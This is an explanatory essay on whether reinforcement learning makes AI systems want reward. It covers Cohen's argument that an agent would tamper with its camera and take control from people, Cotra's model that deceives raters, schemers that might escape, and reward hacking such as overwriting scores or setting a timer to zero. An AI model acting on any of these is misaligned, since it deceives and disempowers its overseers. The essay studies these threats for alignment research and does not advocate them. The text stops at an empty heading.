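This argument infers the goal from the program that chooses the actions, not from the training objective. It assumes that the search uses the reward itself, or a prediction of it that stays accurate in new situations. In chess, the search can correct the network because the rules determine the result of every finished game. Most of the world has no such rules. *Reward Function Design* notes that planners generally judge complex plans with a learned value function, which training shapes into an approximation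 of the reward. The two diverge in unfamiliar situations, which is where inventive plans tend to lead. A cleaning robot whose value function has learned to rate tidy rooms highly might rate a plan to edit its own reward record as worthless, although the plan would bring more reward than any amount of tidying. Turner argues that even AlphaZero does not optimise its reward signal, partly because its evaluations are learned.

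### Learning where reward comes from

Some agents could come to track reward even though nobody built a search for reward into them. In another version of the lever example, the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, and the developers swap the levers many times during training. When the developers swap the levers again after training ends, the network pulls the wrong one a few times and then switches to the other, without any change to its weights.

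The best policy behaves as if it were weighing evidence. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is then four times as likely if the levers have swapped. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 500, four failures in a row raise them to 256 to 500, and a fifth raises them to 1,024 to 500, or about 2 to 1. So the best policy changes levers after five failures in a row, and policy-gradient training can find that policy.

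Cohen thinks that capable agents will need this ability. In the interview, he imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. Suppose each game gives points for one of four things, all equally likely. An agent that always does the same thing would be right in a quarter of the games, so it would score in an average of 12.5 plays out of 50. An agent that tries the four in turn until one scores, then repeats it, would miss 1.5 times on average and score in the other 48.5 plays. To do well, the agent has to treat some observation as evidence about what it should be doing.

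Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what an agent of this kind would conclude about its reward. Their argument rests on six assumptions. The right-hand column draws on Cohen's comments on them in the interview.

| Assumption about the agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a fixed habit can handle |
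| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Agents deliberately designed otherwise, such as one of Cohen's own |
| It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intend | A chess program |
| It can test its hypotheses cheaply | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its range of actions is rich enough to make gaining control of its reward possible | Agents sealed in a room with their operator, whose aims end when the door opens |
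| It can beat weaker opponents wherever winning is possible | Cohen thinks this one is clearly true |

The setting is deliberately favorable to the designers, who have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 correctly reporting how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

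| Situation | Reward if the box sets it | Reward if the camera sets it | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box shows 0.6, nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Box shows 0.6, paper in front of the camera shows 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The test refutes the box hypothesis, but no test could refute the other hypothesis in this way, because the agent learns about its reward only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues say that the agent can never distinguish the message from what the message is about.

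Whether the agent would run the test depends on its prior beliefs and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, normally earns a reward of 0.6 a day, and could earn 1 a day with the paper if the hypothesis is right. Knowing the answer is then worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a day on average, so an agent that loses 1 by running the test makes up the loss after 25 days. An agent that cares about only its next five daily rewards wouldn't run it. An agent that gave the camera hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance wouldn't either, since it would need 2.5 billion days to make up the loss. This is why Cohen exempts the chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about planet Earth and a computer on it that scores the games.

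After the test, the agent would get the most reward by keeping the paper in place permanently. People would object and switch it off, so its best long-term plan is to take control from them first. This step depends on the last two assumptions.

Designers could try to rule out the camera hypothesis by holding up paper themselves during training and pressing a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the hypothesis needs only a small amendment: reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. But he would like researchers to study whether enough such tricks could make the hypothesis too complicated for an agent to consider.

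The box argument assumes an agent that treats its reward as evidence about its goal, so the case that training produces such an agent rests on examples like the video games. That case is a claim about what difficult tasks require, and it doesn't infer the agent's goal from the training objective. But the agent may learn to follow an observation other than the reward used in training. Cohen says that a chatbot might be trying to hear its user say "perfect, that's great", and counts this as maximising reward with a strong bias about where reward comes from. Someone else would say that the chatbot wants praise. It could still tamper with what it hears, but it might not care about the number that the training program uses.

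Cohen also answers the comparison with people, who do not aim at inclusive fitness. Evolution could select only on the children people actually had, whereas a training program with a model of the world could test a policy on simulated sperm banks before any existed. But this would push the policy towards reward only if the model scored the simulated cases correctly. Training with a model in which the box always sets the reward would teach the agent to ignore the paper.

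### Rewards that the designers get wrong

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) gives a version of the learning argument that doesn't require the agent to see its reward. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex to predict, then to imitate people at computers, and finally to do many kinds of difficult work, with human ratings among its rewards. Cotra assumes that this makes Alex a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world. Alex would probably also understand its own training, because it reads about machine learning, does research in the field and deals constantly with the people who rate it. Cotra calls this situational awareness, and judged that GPT-3 had little of it.

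The people who rate Alex will sometimes be wrong. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would get more reward by hiding its discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Suppose raters grade 1,000 answers, approve whatever matches their beliefs, and are wrong about ten of the questions.

| How the model answers | Approved where the raters are right | Approved where they are wrong | Total |
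|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Truthfully, with six memorised exceptions | 990 | 6 | 996 |
| By predicting what the raters will approve | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

If the company corrects nine of the ten mistakes, the truthful model still scores lower, with 999. If it corrects all ten, the two strategies score the same, so the reward doesn't favor honesty. Cotra calls the third strategy "playing the training game", and thinks that better raters or extra safety tests would mostly change how the model plays it. The company can always have better-informed people check the raters, but someone has to check last, and the model can aim to please them.

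The table also shows a weakness in the argument, because memorised exceptions capture more than half of the gain without a model of the raters. In Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra answers that fixed rules work badly when tasks are very diverse, and that working out how to maximise reward in each case does better the more often the cases are new. Training also has to come across the strategy, since a policy-gradient method reinforces only what the policy has tried. Cotra thinks it would be brittle to bet that training strong enough to produce such a capable model would miss a strategy that reliably earns more. That is a good reason not to rely on the model being honest, but it isn't evidence that training will find the strategy.

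Cotra describes results that would weaken the argument. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Doing this repeatedly, for many abilities, would show that they understood how training departs from maximising reward.

Cotra's argument, like Cohen's, begins with what training would favour in a capable agent and doesn't assume that the objective becomes the goal. It also doesn't establish that Alex would want reward, since Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with a mixture of other motives, as people did under natural selection. A model with some other long-term aim would also have reason to score well while people control its training, since a low score could lead to updates that change the aim. If Cotra is right, a capable model will understand the reward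 process and act to satisfy it, but it could be doing so to achieve some other goal.

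## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Turner agrees that reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but denies that an agent therefore comes to care about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of going out for pizza. You might go because you think the pizza shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see your friends. Tasting the pizza triggers a reward signal in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. You become more likely to go out for pizza with friends, but none of those thoughts was about reward. If you had gone because the pizza would "activate my reward circuitry", that thought would have grown stronger too, and you might gradually have come to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default.

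The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot recognises rubbish and picks it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to press the button again, and nothing in its training has made it want that. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that keeps pressing the button would stop clearing rubbish. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its aims, so it could be dangerous even if it doesn't want reward.

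The essay first said that reward strengthens the computations that produced it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general statement and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. One reason for caution about the original statement is that a positive reward below the baseline makes the action that earned it less likely.

### Three separate claims

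In a follow-up, Turner separates three claims that the essay had conflated: that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward signal. The first two claims could be true even if training produced an agent that pursues reward.

The definitional view gets some support from theorems guaranteeing that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that collects the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume an agent that tries everything, and that if they applied to people, anyone would travel to the far side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug if one existed there. The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out in the comments that an agent that explored perfectly would eventually drop an anvil on its own head.

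Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objects that the essay's title is misleading because the algorithm and the policy have separate optimisation targets, and reward can be the algorithm's target without being the policy's. This is the distinction between a training objective and a goal, and it removes much of the disagreement. Turner had thought that a well-known paper, which proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, made the definitional mistake. After Ngo's objection, he reread the paper and found it much less wrong.

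Others doubted that many researchers held the definitional view. Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger said that a paper they had co-written three years earlier already contained the point, and Hubinger thought that most serious alignment researchers understood it. Turner replied that a senior researcher had made exactly this mistake when asked privately what a particular training set-up would produce. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that he often had to explain that reward may not be the goal, but he thought that people understood the point and had not applied it to the rest of their reasoning. These anecdotes can't show how common the mistake was, but Bengio's argument about systems that cheat for reward, published a year after the essay, contains the same gap.

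Designers usually treat a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is, while Turner treats it as a schedule for updating the agent. A trainer might first reward a cleaning robot for approaching rubbish, then only for picking it up, and finally only for putting it in the bin. The trainer wanted clean floors throughout and never valued approaching rubbish for its own sake. Turner considers this practice, known as reward shaping, the most prominent counterexample to the usual view. Hubinger replies that designers often do write reward functions as objectives, and that an idealised planner could maximise one directly. Ngo adds that if we reward agents for lying, we will tend to get less honest agents. Turner agrees that designers shouldn't reward obviously bad behaviour. On his view, the choice of reward function still matters, but designers can't infer the agent's goal from it.

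Whether the prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward holds depends most on the kind of agent. Byrnes thought parts of the essay read like confident claims about all reinforcement learning, which is a way of stating a problem and covers very different programs. In September 2023, Turner restricted the prediction to policy-gradient methods, which leaves out programs that search for reward as they act. One critic calls the remaining class narrow and largely obsolete, but developers train language models with policy-gradient methods, so the prediction still covers them. The lever example illustrates a stronger objection, that a policy trained this way may itself learn to track reward.

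### Agents that ran past the coin

In the best-known experiment where agents learned a goal other than the rewarded outcome, small networks learned the video game CoinRun from scratch. The game's character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained agents with a policy-gradient method on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

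An agent that runs to the right will pick up many coins by accident, so its score means little without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking at random, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it. A better result was possible, since another agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels after a person chose the correct one of two guesses at the reward and the agent trained further.

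In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the coin invisible. The agent's average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so seeing the coin hardly affected what it did.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. They also examined the critic, a part of the network that learns to estimate future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin in the picture. So one reward had produced a policy that headed right and a critic that valued the wall, and neither tracked the coin. Planners that judge their plans with a learned estimate of reward could go wrong in the same way, because the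 estimate may not track what was actually rewarded.

What the agents learned depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, the agents became much more likely to go for it. But the experiment separated the coin only from the end of the level, not from the reward, because reaching the coin and getting the reward were the same event in all these levels. It therefore can't show whether an agent that seeks the coin would still seek it if it gave no reward.

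The agents also had no memory and no input showing their reward, so they couldn't have discovered that running right no longer earned it. CoinRun is a counterexample to the general rule that training on a reward produces an agent that pursues it, but it is weak evidence about systems that know what reward is.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did receive its past rewards as an input. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing some for each wrong one. During training, a guide that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. When the researchers substituted a guide that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it anyway and scored far below an agent that moved at random. The repeated penalties were there in its input, but training had never given it a reason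 to stop following a guide.

### Whether training favours wanting reward

Neither experiment addresses the argument that a capable agent will score better by aiming at reward than by trying to complete the task. Cotra makes this argument, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also raised it in the comments on the essay. Christiano expected gradient descent to select the better-scoring policy over time.

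Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, imagined how this might begin. A curious agent that receives its reward as an input notices it and considers whether increasing it would be good or bad. Even if the agent answers "bad", Dai argued, the training procedure would find that a slightly greater tendency to answer "good" brings more reward. Pope replied that policy-gradient methods learn from what the agent tries, so they couldn't discover this if the agent never answered "good".

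A simplified calculation shows how much the result of training depends on the starting point. The two motives can be treated as two actions in the earlier policy-gradient example, with the average reward as the baseline. Suppose acting for reward earns 1 per task and acting for the task earns 0.99. If the policy acts for reward with probability p and the learning rate is 1, each attempt raises the logarithm of the odds of acting for reward by an average of 2 × p × (1 − p) × 0.01, which is tiny when p is tiny.

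| How often the policy acts for reward at the start | Attempts until it does so half the time |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time | About 5,400 |
| 0.01% of the time | About 500,000 |
| Never | Training doesn't get there |

Real networks don't draw a motive at random for each task, and an update in one situation changes behaviour in others, so a rare motive could spread faster than in this calculation. But the calculation illustrates both sides' points. A small, steady advantage is enough for Christiano's policy to win eventually, and whether it wins within a given amount of training depends on how often the agent follows it at the start.

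Christiano also argued that incomplete exploration would leave an agent aiming at the task only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Byrnes replied that the reward and the task might match well enough in the first examples for the agent to become attached to the task, and that once it understood its situation, it could avoid experiences that would change its aims. For instance, an agent that had learned to be honest might avoid tricking its rater because it foresaw that the reward would teach it to trick people. Daniel Filan doubted that such caution would last, since complicated environments reward trying new things.

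Lukas Finnveden thought that Byrnes's account worked better where reward and the task diverge rarely but dramatically, as when an agent could seize control of its reward. With human ratings, an agent can almost always score slightly higher by considering what the rater will like. That seems right, and human ratings are the more worrying case, because an agent can't avoid small temptations that come with nearly every task.

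Turner had also assumed that a system would start reinforcement learning knowing nothing about reward. He argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early, but that by the time the system learned about reward, it would already care about other things, much as people value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. The follow-up withdraws this argument because a language model already knows about reward from pretraining, so reinforcement may strengthen thoughts about reward. In the table's terms, pretraining can move a model out of the bottom row. Turner had noted in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed the effect of pretraining.

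Turner gives two more reasons why he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned from text that smart AIs always seek reward, and a model that believes it is a smart AI may do the same. Developers have also found it easier than he expected to make a model pursue the goals they choose, so they could probably get one to prioritize reward just by telling it to.

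### Gaming a task and pursuing the reward

Many readers took the frequent cheating of language models as proof that the essay was wrong. Turner replies that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. He traces the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, whose definition covered both. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce an output that scores well. Reward optimisation means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and a grader checks it on five examples.

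| What the model does | Score | Does the function sort other lists? | Turner's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a sorting function | 5 out of 5 | Yes | None, as this is the intended behaviour |
| Writes code that returns the five expected answers, because it treats passing the tests as the task | 5 out of 5 | No | Specification gaming |
| Writes the same code, because it wants the reward | 5 out of 5 | No | Reward optimisation |
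| Overwrites the record of its score | Whatever it likes | No | Reward optimisation, by tampering |

The model behaves the same way in both middle rows, so cheating alone can't show that a model wants reward. The CoinRun failure is a different problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues explain that in specification gaming the designers' scoring is wrong, while in goal misgeneralisation the scoring is right but fits more than one goal. The CoinRun agents lost reward by running past the coin, whereas the model in the middle rows gets full marks.

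Specification gaming is common, and telling a model not to do it doesn't always help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports the rates on one task under different instructions. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain all of the cheating. The figures fit both a model that wants its score and one that has learned to make tests pass by any means.

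The categories are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Commenters on the follow-up discussed a model that was asked to make a function run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. One thought this looked like an attack on the reward itself. Another classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which makes changing it specification gaming. By that standard, the agent in Cohen's example that puts paper in front of the camera is only gaming its specification, although Cohen describes it as wanting reward.

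Another commenter asked whether the distinction matters, since both kinds of model cheat and would differ only when they had the chance to overwrite their reward. One reply was that it changes what developers should work on. If a model will pursue its reward, the main problems are protecting the reward and choosing it well, and developers need to worry less that the model has learned some other goal.

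Turner thinks that what researchers have observed so far is almost entirely specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude very rarely altered its own reward function. That experiment is evidence only about tampering. The follow-up says that there were no experimental data on models that choose actions to maximise reward without tampering, and no reliable way to test for this motive. OpenAI has since designed a test that makes a model choose between what a grader rewards and what its user, developer or another authority wants instead.

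### Two predictions

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser, and has set out what would count against this prediction. The evidence would be a credible published demonstration of a system that, given a clear choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from an instruction to maximise reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

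The other prediction concerns the cause of such behaviour. Refuting it would require both the demonstration above and evidence that the behaviour did not come from stories about AI. Researchers could provide that evidence by reproducing the behaviour in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, by showing that it persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are reliably removed, or by credibly tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

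The requirement to influence the signal makes the first prediction easier to defend than the essay's original claim. To pass the pizza test, an agent only has to reliably prefer reward to the task. A model that always worked out which answer its grader would score highest, and gave that answer openly, could pass without tampering or deceiving anyone. Most people would say that such a model wanted reward, but it would not contradict Turner's prediction.

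The second prediction concerns an ultimate explanation. A model that pursued reward because it had read that AIs do so would still have reward as its goal. But the source of that goal matters to developers, because they could address a stereotype by changing the pretraining text, whereas they would need to change the reinforcement learning if it produced the tendency without the text's influence.

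## The view that training leaves several motives possible

Cotra and Turner disagree about what trained agents will want, but they agree that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Many motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so one could accept this and conclude only that training leaves several motives possible. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research take this middle position in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They observe that people who expect AIs to pursue reward, to have a collection of habits, or to have nearly arbitrary long-term goals all justify their predictions in the same way. Each group argues that an AI with the motive it expects would behave in ways that reinforcement learning strengthens.

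In their model, many cognitive patterns together produce an AI's decisions. A cognitive pattern is a computation in the network that affects its actions, perhaps only in some situations. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern's influence is how much the network's actions depend on it, which researchers could estimate by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the action probabilities change. A pattern is selected when it gains influence, and this tends to happen when the behaviour it causes leads to its own selection.

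In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions it "believes" will lead to some outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network has a separate part that stores desires. A motive can be as narrow as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one.

To work out which motives training would strengthen, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect the reward through the tests and the score. The reward, through the weight updates, determines how much influence a pattern has in the deployed agent. That influence has further effects, such as power the agent might gain.

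Suppose the training program copies each reward into a log file, and the agent wants the logged number to be high. If the agent can raise that number only by writing code that passes more tests, the reward used for training rises too, and training strengthens the motive. If the agent learns to edit the log directly, the reward used for training doesn't change, so the edit doesn't strengthen the motive. Whether training strengthens a motive can therefore depend on what the agent can do.

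### Causes of selection, consequences of it, and bundles

Under this simplified graph, three kinds of motive can earn the most reward. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that closely causes selection, for its own sake. "Fitness" here means success in gaining influence, not having descendants. An agent that wants reward is the best-known example, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up by Mallen, describes several types:

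- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants the quantity that basic policy-gradient methods use to reinforce its current action. This is the sum of present and later rewards, with later ones discounted. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives 20 steps later counts for only about 1.2, so this agent would rather have 2 now. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, and in that case the two types behave alike.
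- A deployment-influence seeker wants to affect what the AI does once it is in use, and would give up reward for this. It might refuse a high reward for bad behaviour if accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

A schemer wants something that would result from being selected. The usual example is an AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and tries to do well in training because it could make more of them after deployment. Schemers may not earn the highest reward, since they sometimes have reason to risk their position, for instance by trying to escape, and could mistake a trap for a real opportunity.

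The remaining possibility is a bundle of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. The coding agent might have one drive to make tests pass, including mistaken tests, and another to write what the reward model likes. With the right balance between them, it would earn as much reward as an agent that wanted reward, though neither drive is about reward. The drives can also depend on the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic, that cared about gaming its tasks when coding but behaved well in chats.

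When the reward is flawed, this list does not include the motive of doing what the developers intended, because an agent that does only what they want will lose points on a mistaken test. Developers can fix the test, or they can change the instructions to ask for the behaviour that already earns reward. With the second technique, called inoculation prompting, an agent loses fewer points by following instructions.

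### Reward as an end or as a means

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses employees to illustrate a distinction that corresponds to the one between a fitness-seeker and a schemer. One engineer enjoys getting good performance reviews, while another wants them to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. Both aim at good reviews. A colleague who just wants to make good widgets might get equally good reviews without aiming at them.

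Cotra describes a model that scores well to protect some other aim, so it would want reward as a means to that aim. Carlsmith doubts that scoring well would reliably protect the aim, because training keeps adjusting the network even then and could change its goals along with its skills. Carlsmith still put the chance that ordinary methods would produce such a model at about 25%, assuming the model is capable, pursues goals and understands its situation.

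"It wants reward" is ambiguous even when reward is the AI's final goal. An AI that wants reward only for the current episode has no direct reason to care about what happens afterwards, but one that wants as much reward as possible over all time has a reason to seek lasting power. Carlsmith classes the second AI as a schemer if it does well in training in order to get that power. An AI could also care about different parts of the scoring process, such as how the sensor readings look, what a human rater thinks or which number ends up in a database. These usually go together in training, but an AI that controlled one of them might not care about the others.

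### Three systems with the same training record

Suppose developers train three systems to round prices to the nearest euro. A grader marks their answers against an answer file, which the systems can read. During training the file contains no mistakes, and every price happens to end in more than 50 cents. One system learns to round, one copies the file, and one drops the cents and adds one euro.

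| Price | Answer in the file | Does the task | Follows the grader | Repeats a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: €3.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training: €8.90 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| New: €5.20, with a mistake in the file | 52 | 5 | 52 | 6 |
| New: €6.80, with a mistake in the file | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

All three systems get full marks throughout training, so the rewards give no reason to expect one over the others, as with Turner's red goal square. A mistake by the grader doesn't always distinguish the systems either, since rounding and the habit both give 7 in the last row.

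Had the file contained mistakes during training, selection would have favoured copying it, as it favoured predicting the raters in Cotra's example.

### What favours one motive over another

Mallen and Shlegeris call the influences other than selection "implicit priors", and compare the whole process to Bayesian updating. The likelihood of a motive after training depends on how likely it was beforehand as well as on how strongly training favoured it. Suppose the pretrained network is 1,000 times as likely to round as to copy the file, and training multiplies the odds of copying by 50. Rounding is still 20 times as likely as copying. If the same amount of further training has the same effect, copying becomes 2.5 times as likely as rounding.

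What a model learned in pretraining matters most when later training is light. Mallen and Shlegeris thought that many 2025 models had finished reinforcement learning without adopting some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because the models never tried them. Developers can also make the intended motive more salient by describing it to the model in writing.

Training may favour a single general goal because it is simpler than several narrow ones. Cotra argued that fixed rules work badly on very diverse tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris add that training strengthens a narrow drive only on tasks where it applies, but strengthens a general reward-seeking motive on every new task where the agent can work out what earns reward. This argument depends on varied training. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one drive for each may be enough.

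Carlsmith points out that simplicity could influence a model's goal in two ways. A simple goal might take up less of the network and leave more room for skills that earn reward, or training might favour simple solutions even when they earn no more reward. The first effect is easier to predict because we know that training selects for reward, while we understand its other biases poorly.

Pressure for speed in training favours habits over scheming, because habits need little reasoning, while a schemer has to work out why doing well in training serves its long-term aim. A schemer that only needs to seek reward in training might lose the unused reasoning and end up wanting reward for its own sake.

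The order of learning can matter too. Suppose an agent tries to cheat early in training, gets caught a few times and stops trying. A subtler version of the cheat might have earned more reward, but the agent never discovers it. Another agent with the same reward function might happen to try the subtle version first and keep cheating. This resembles Byrnes's suggestion that an agent could become attached to its task before it learns about reward.

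These influences favor different motives, and nobody has measured how strong they are in a large model. This view is therefore more useful for listing the motives that could survive training than for predicting which one will.

### Counting possible motives

Some people try to predict which motive training will produce by counting the possible ones. As Carlsmith describes the argument, a system that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the task or the reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. Because there are many more possible schemers, the argument goes, we should expect training to produce one. If this argument worked, it would also count against the slogan "it wants reward", since wanting reward is one of the specific goals.

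Carlsmith gives the strict version of this argument little weight. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Even if there were 2^100 schemers for every other suitable system, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would overcome the difference, and large training runs have far more steps than that. Carlsmith does accept a looser version, that the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless something in training prevents it.

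Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They apply the same reasoning to a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and almost every rule that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong. The network learned to add, although counting these rules would lead us to expect it to fail on new sums. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their examples and fail elsewhere, which shows that such networks exist even though ordinary training didn't find them.

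The result of a count also depends on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is one in three if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, one in two if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and one in four if we choose its midpoint at random. The chance has no definite value until we know how someone picks the line. Similarly, we can't say what share of possible AIs are schemers without knowing how training picks one.

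Defenders reply that we should count settings of the weights rather than goals. Simple rules correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. But then the argument depends mostly on simplicity, and the dispute is about what training favours. In the comments, the 2026 post's writer accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers train real systems.

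The addition example shows that a raw count is a poor guide to training. It is weaker evidence against scheming in particular, because a schemer would also give right answers to new sums. Belrose and Pope offer more direct evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. Carlsmith replied that if training's actual biases count against schemers, it would be better to argue for that directly. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims that training favours wanting reward.

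### Limits that Mallen and Shlegeris concede

In the simple graph, reward is the only cause of selection, but developers also test a model before releasing it and change the training if they dislike the result. A model that openly pursued reward could fail those tests. The testing would then favour either the intended motives or motives that lead a model to pass tests, including scheming.

Mallen and Shlegeris also say that their model would help little if training depends heavily on its early steps, or if later AIs shape their successors' motives in fine detail. The model doesn't cover AIs reflecting on their own motives and revising them, which a commenter expects to be one of the main influences on powerful AIs.

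Training may also change what an agent believes instead of what it wants. Suppose an agent that wants to help loses reward for refusing to copy a wrong answer. It might come to want to copy answers, or it might conclude that the developers wanted it to copy them. An agent that had changed in the first way would behave differently from one that had changed in the second if the developers later explained that they didn't want copying.

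Mallen and Shlegeris note that this definition of a motive can describe any behaviour, because we can always say that an AI in a given situation wants to take the action it takes. This lets them treat habits and long-term plans in the same framework, but it also means that finding a motive that fits past behaviour shows very little.

### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

Training on reward can produce a reflex, which a system repeats even after learning that it no longer brings reward. It can also produce flexible pursuit of reward, in which the system changes its method when circumstances change. The first of Branwen's two lever-pulling networks had a reflex, and the second, which had a memory, pursued reward flexibly.

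Suppose a grader scored answers higher if they ended with an assurance that the work had been checked. A user tells the model that these assurances are worthless and asks it to stop. If the model agrees and then adds one to its next answer, the assurance is probably a reflex. A model pursuing the user's approval would drop it and look for something this user does like. Many verbal habits that annoy chatbot users look like reflexes, since they persist after the user objects.

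An annoying habit that came from reward is therefore weak evidence that a model wants reward. Flexible behaviour is better evidence of a goal, but the goal need not be reward. An agent that tries three ways round an obstacle may be pursuing a high score or just trying to finish the job.

The same network might pursue its score persistently in exercises that look like graded tests and show no interest in scores when someone asks for advice about a program. Neither observation would show what the network wants in general. The difference between reflexes and pursuing a goal is also a matter of degree. As developers train a network on more varied tasks, its reflexes can come to depend on more features of the situation, and a large enough collection of them can adapt almost as well as a single goal would.

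## Whether humans and animals want their own reward signals

Natural selection did not make people aim at inclusive fitness, but it gave them brains that learn from rewards during their lives. Reinforcement learning resembles this learning more than it resembles selection over generations. The claim that a model "wants reward" is therefore closer to the claim that people and animals want their own reward signals than to the claim that they want descendants.

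"Reward" can mean the thing obtained, such as a drop of juice, or the pleasure of drinking it. It can also mean the brain's teaching signal, which is activity that changes the connections between neurons so that the animal behaves differently next time. Only the teaching signal has the same function as reward in training a network. Popular accounts often merge it with pleasure. For example, a Stanford article on addiction (2025) describes dopamine as a chemical messenger that "makes us feel good and reinforces the behavior".

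### Where reward signals come from

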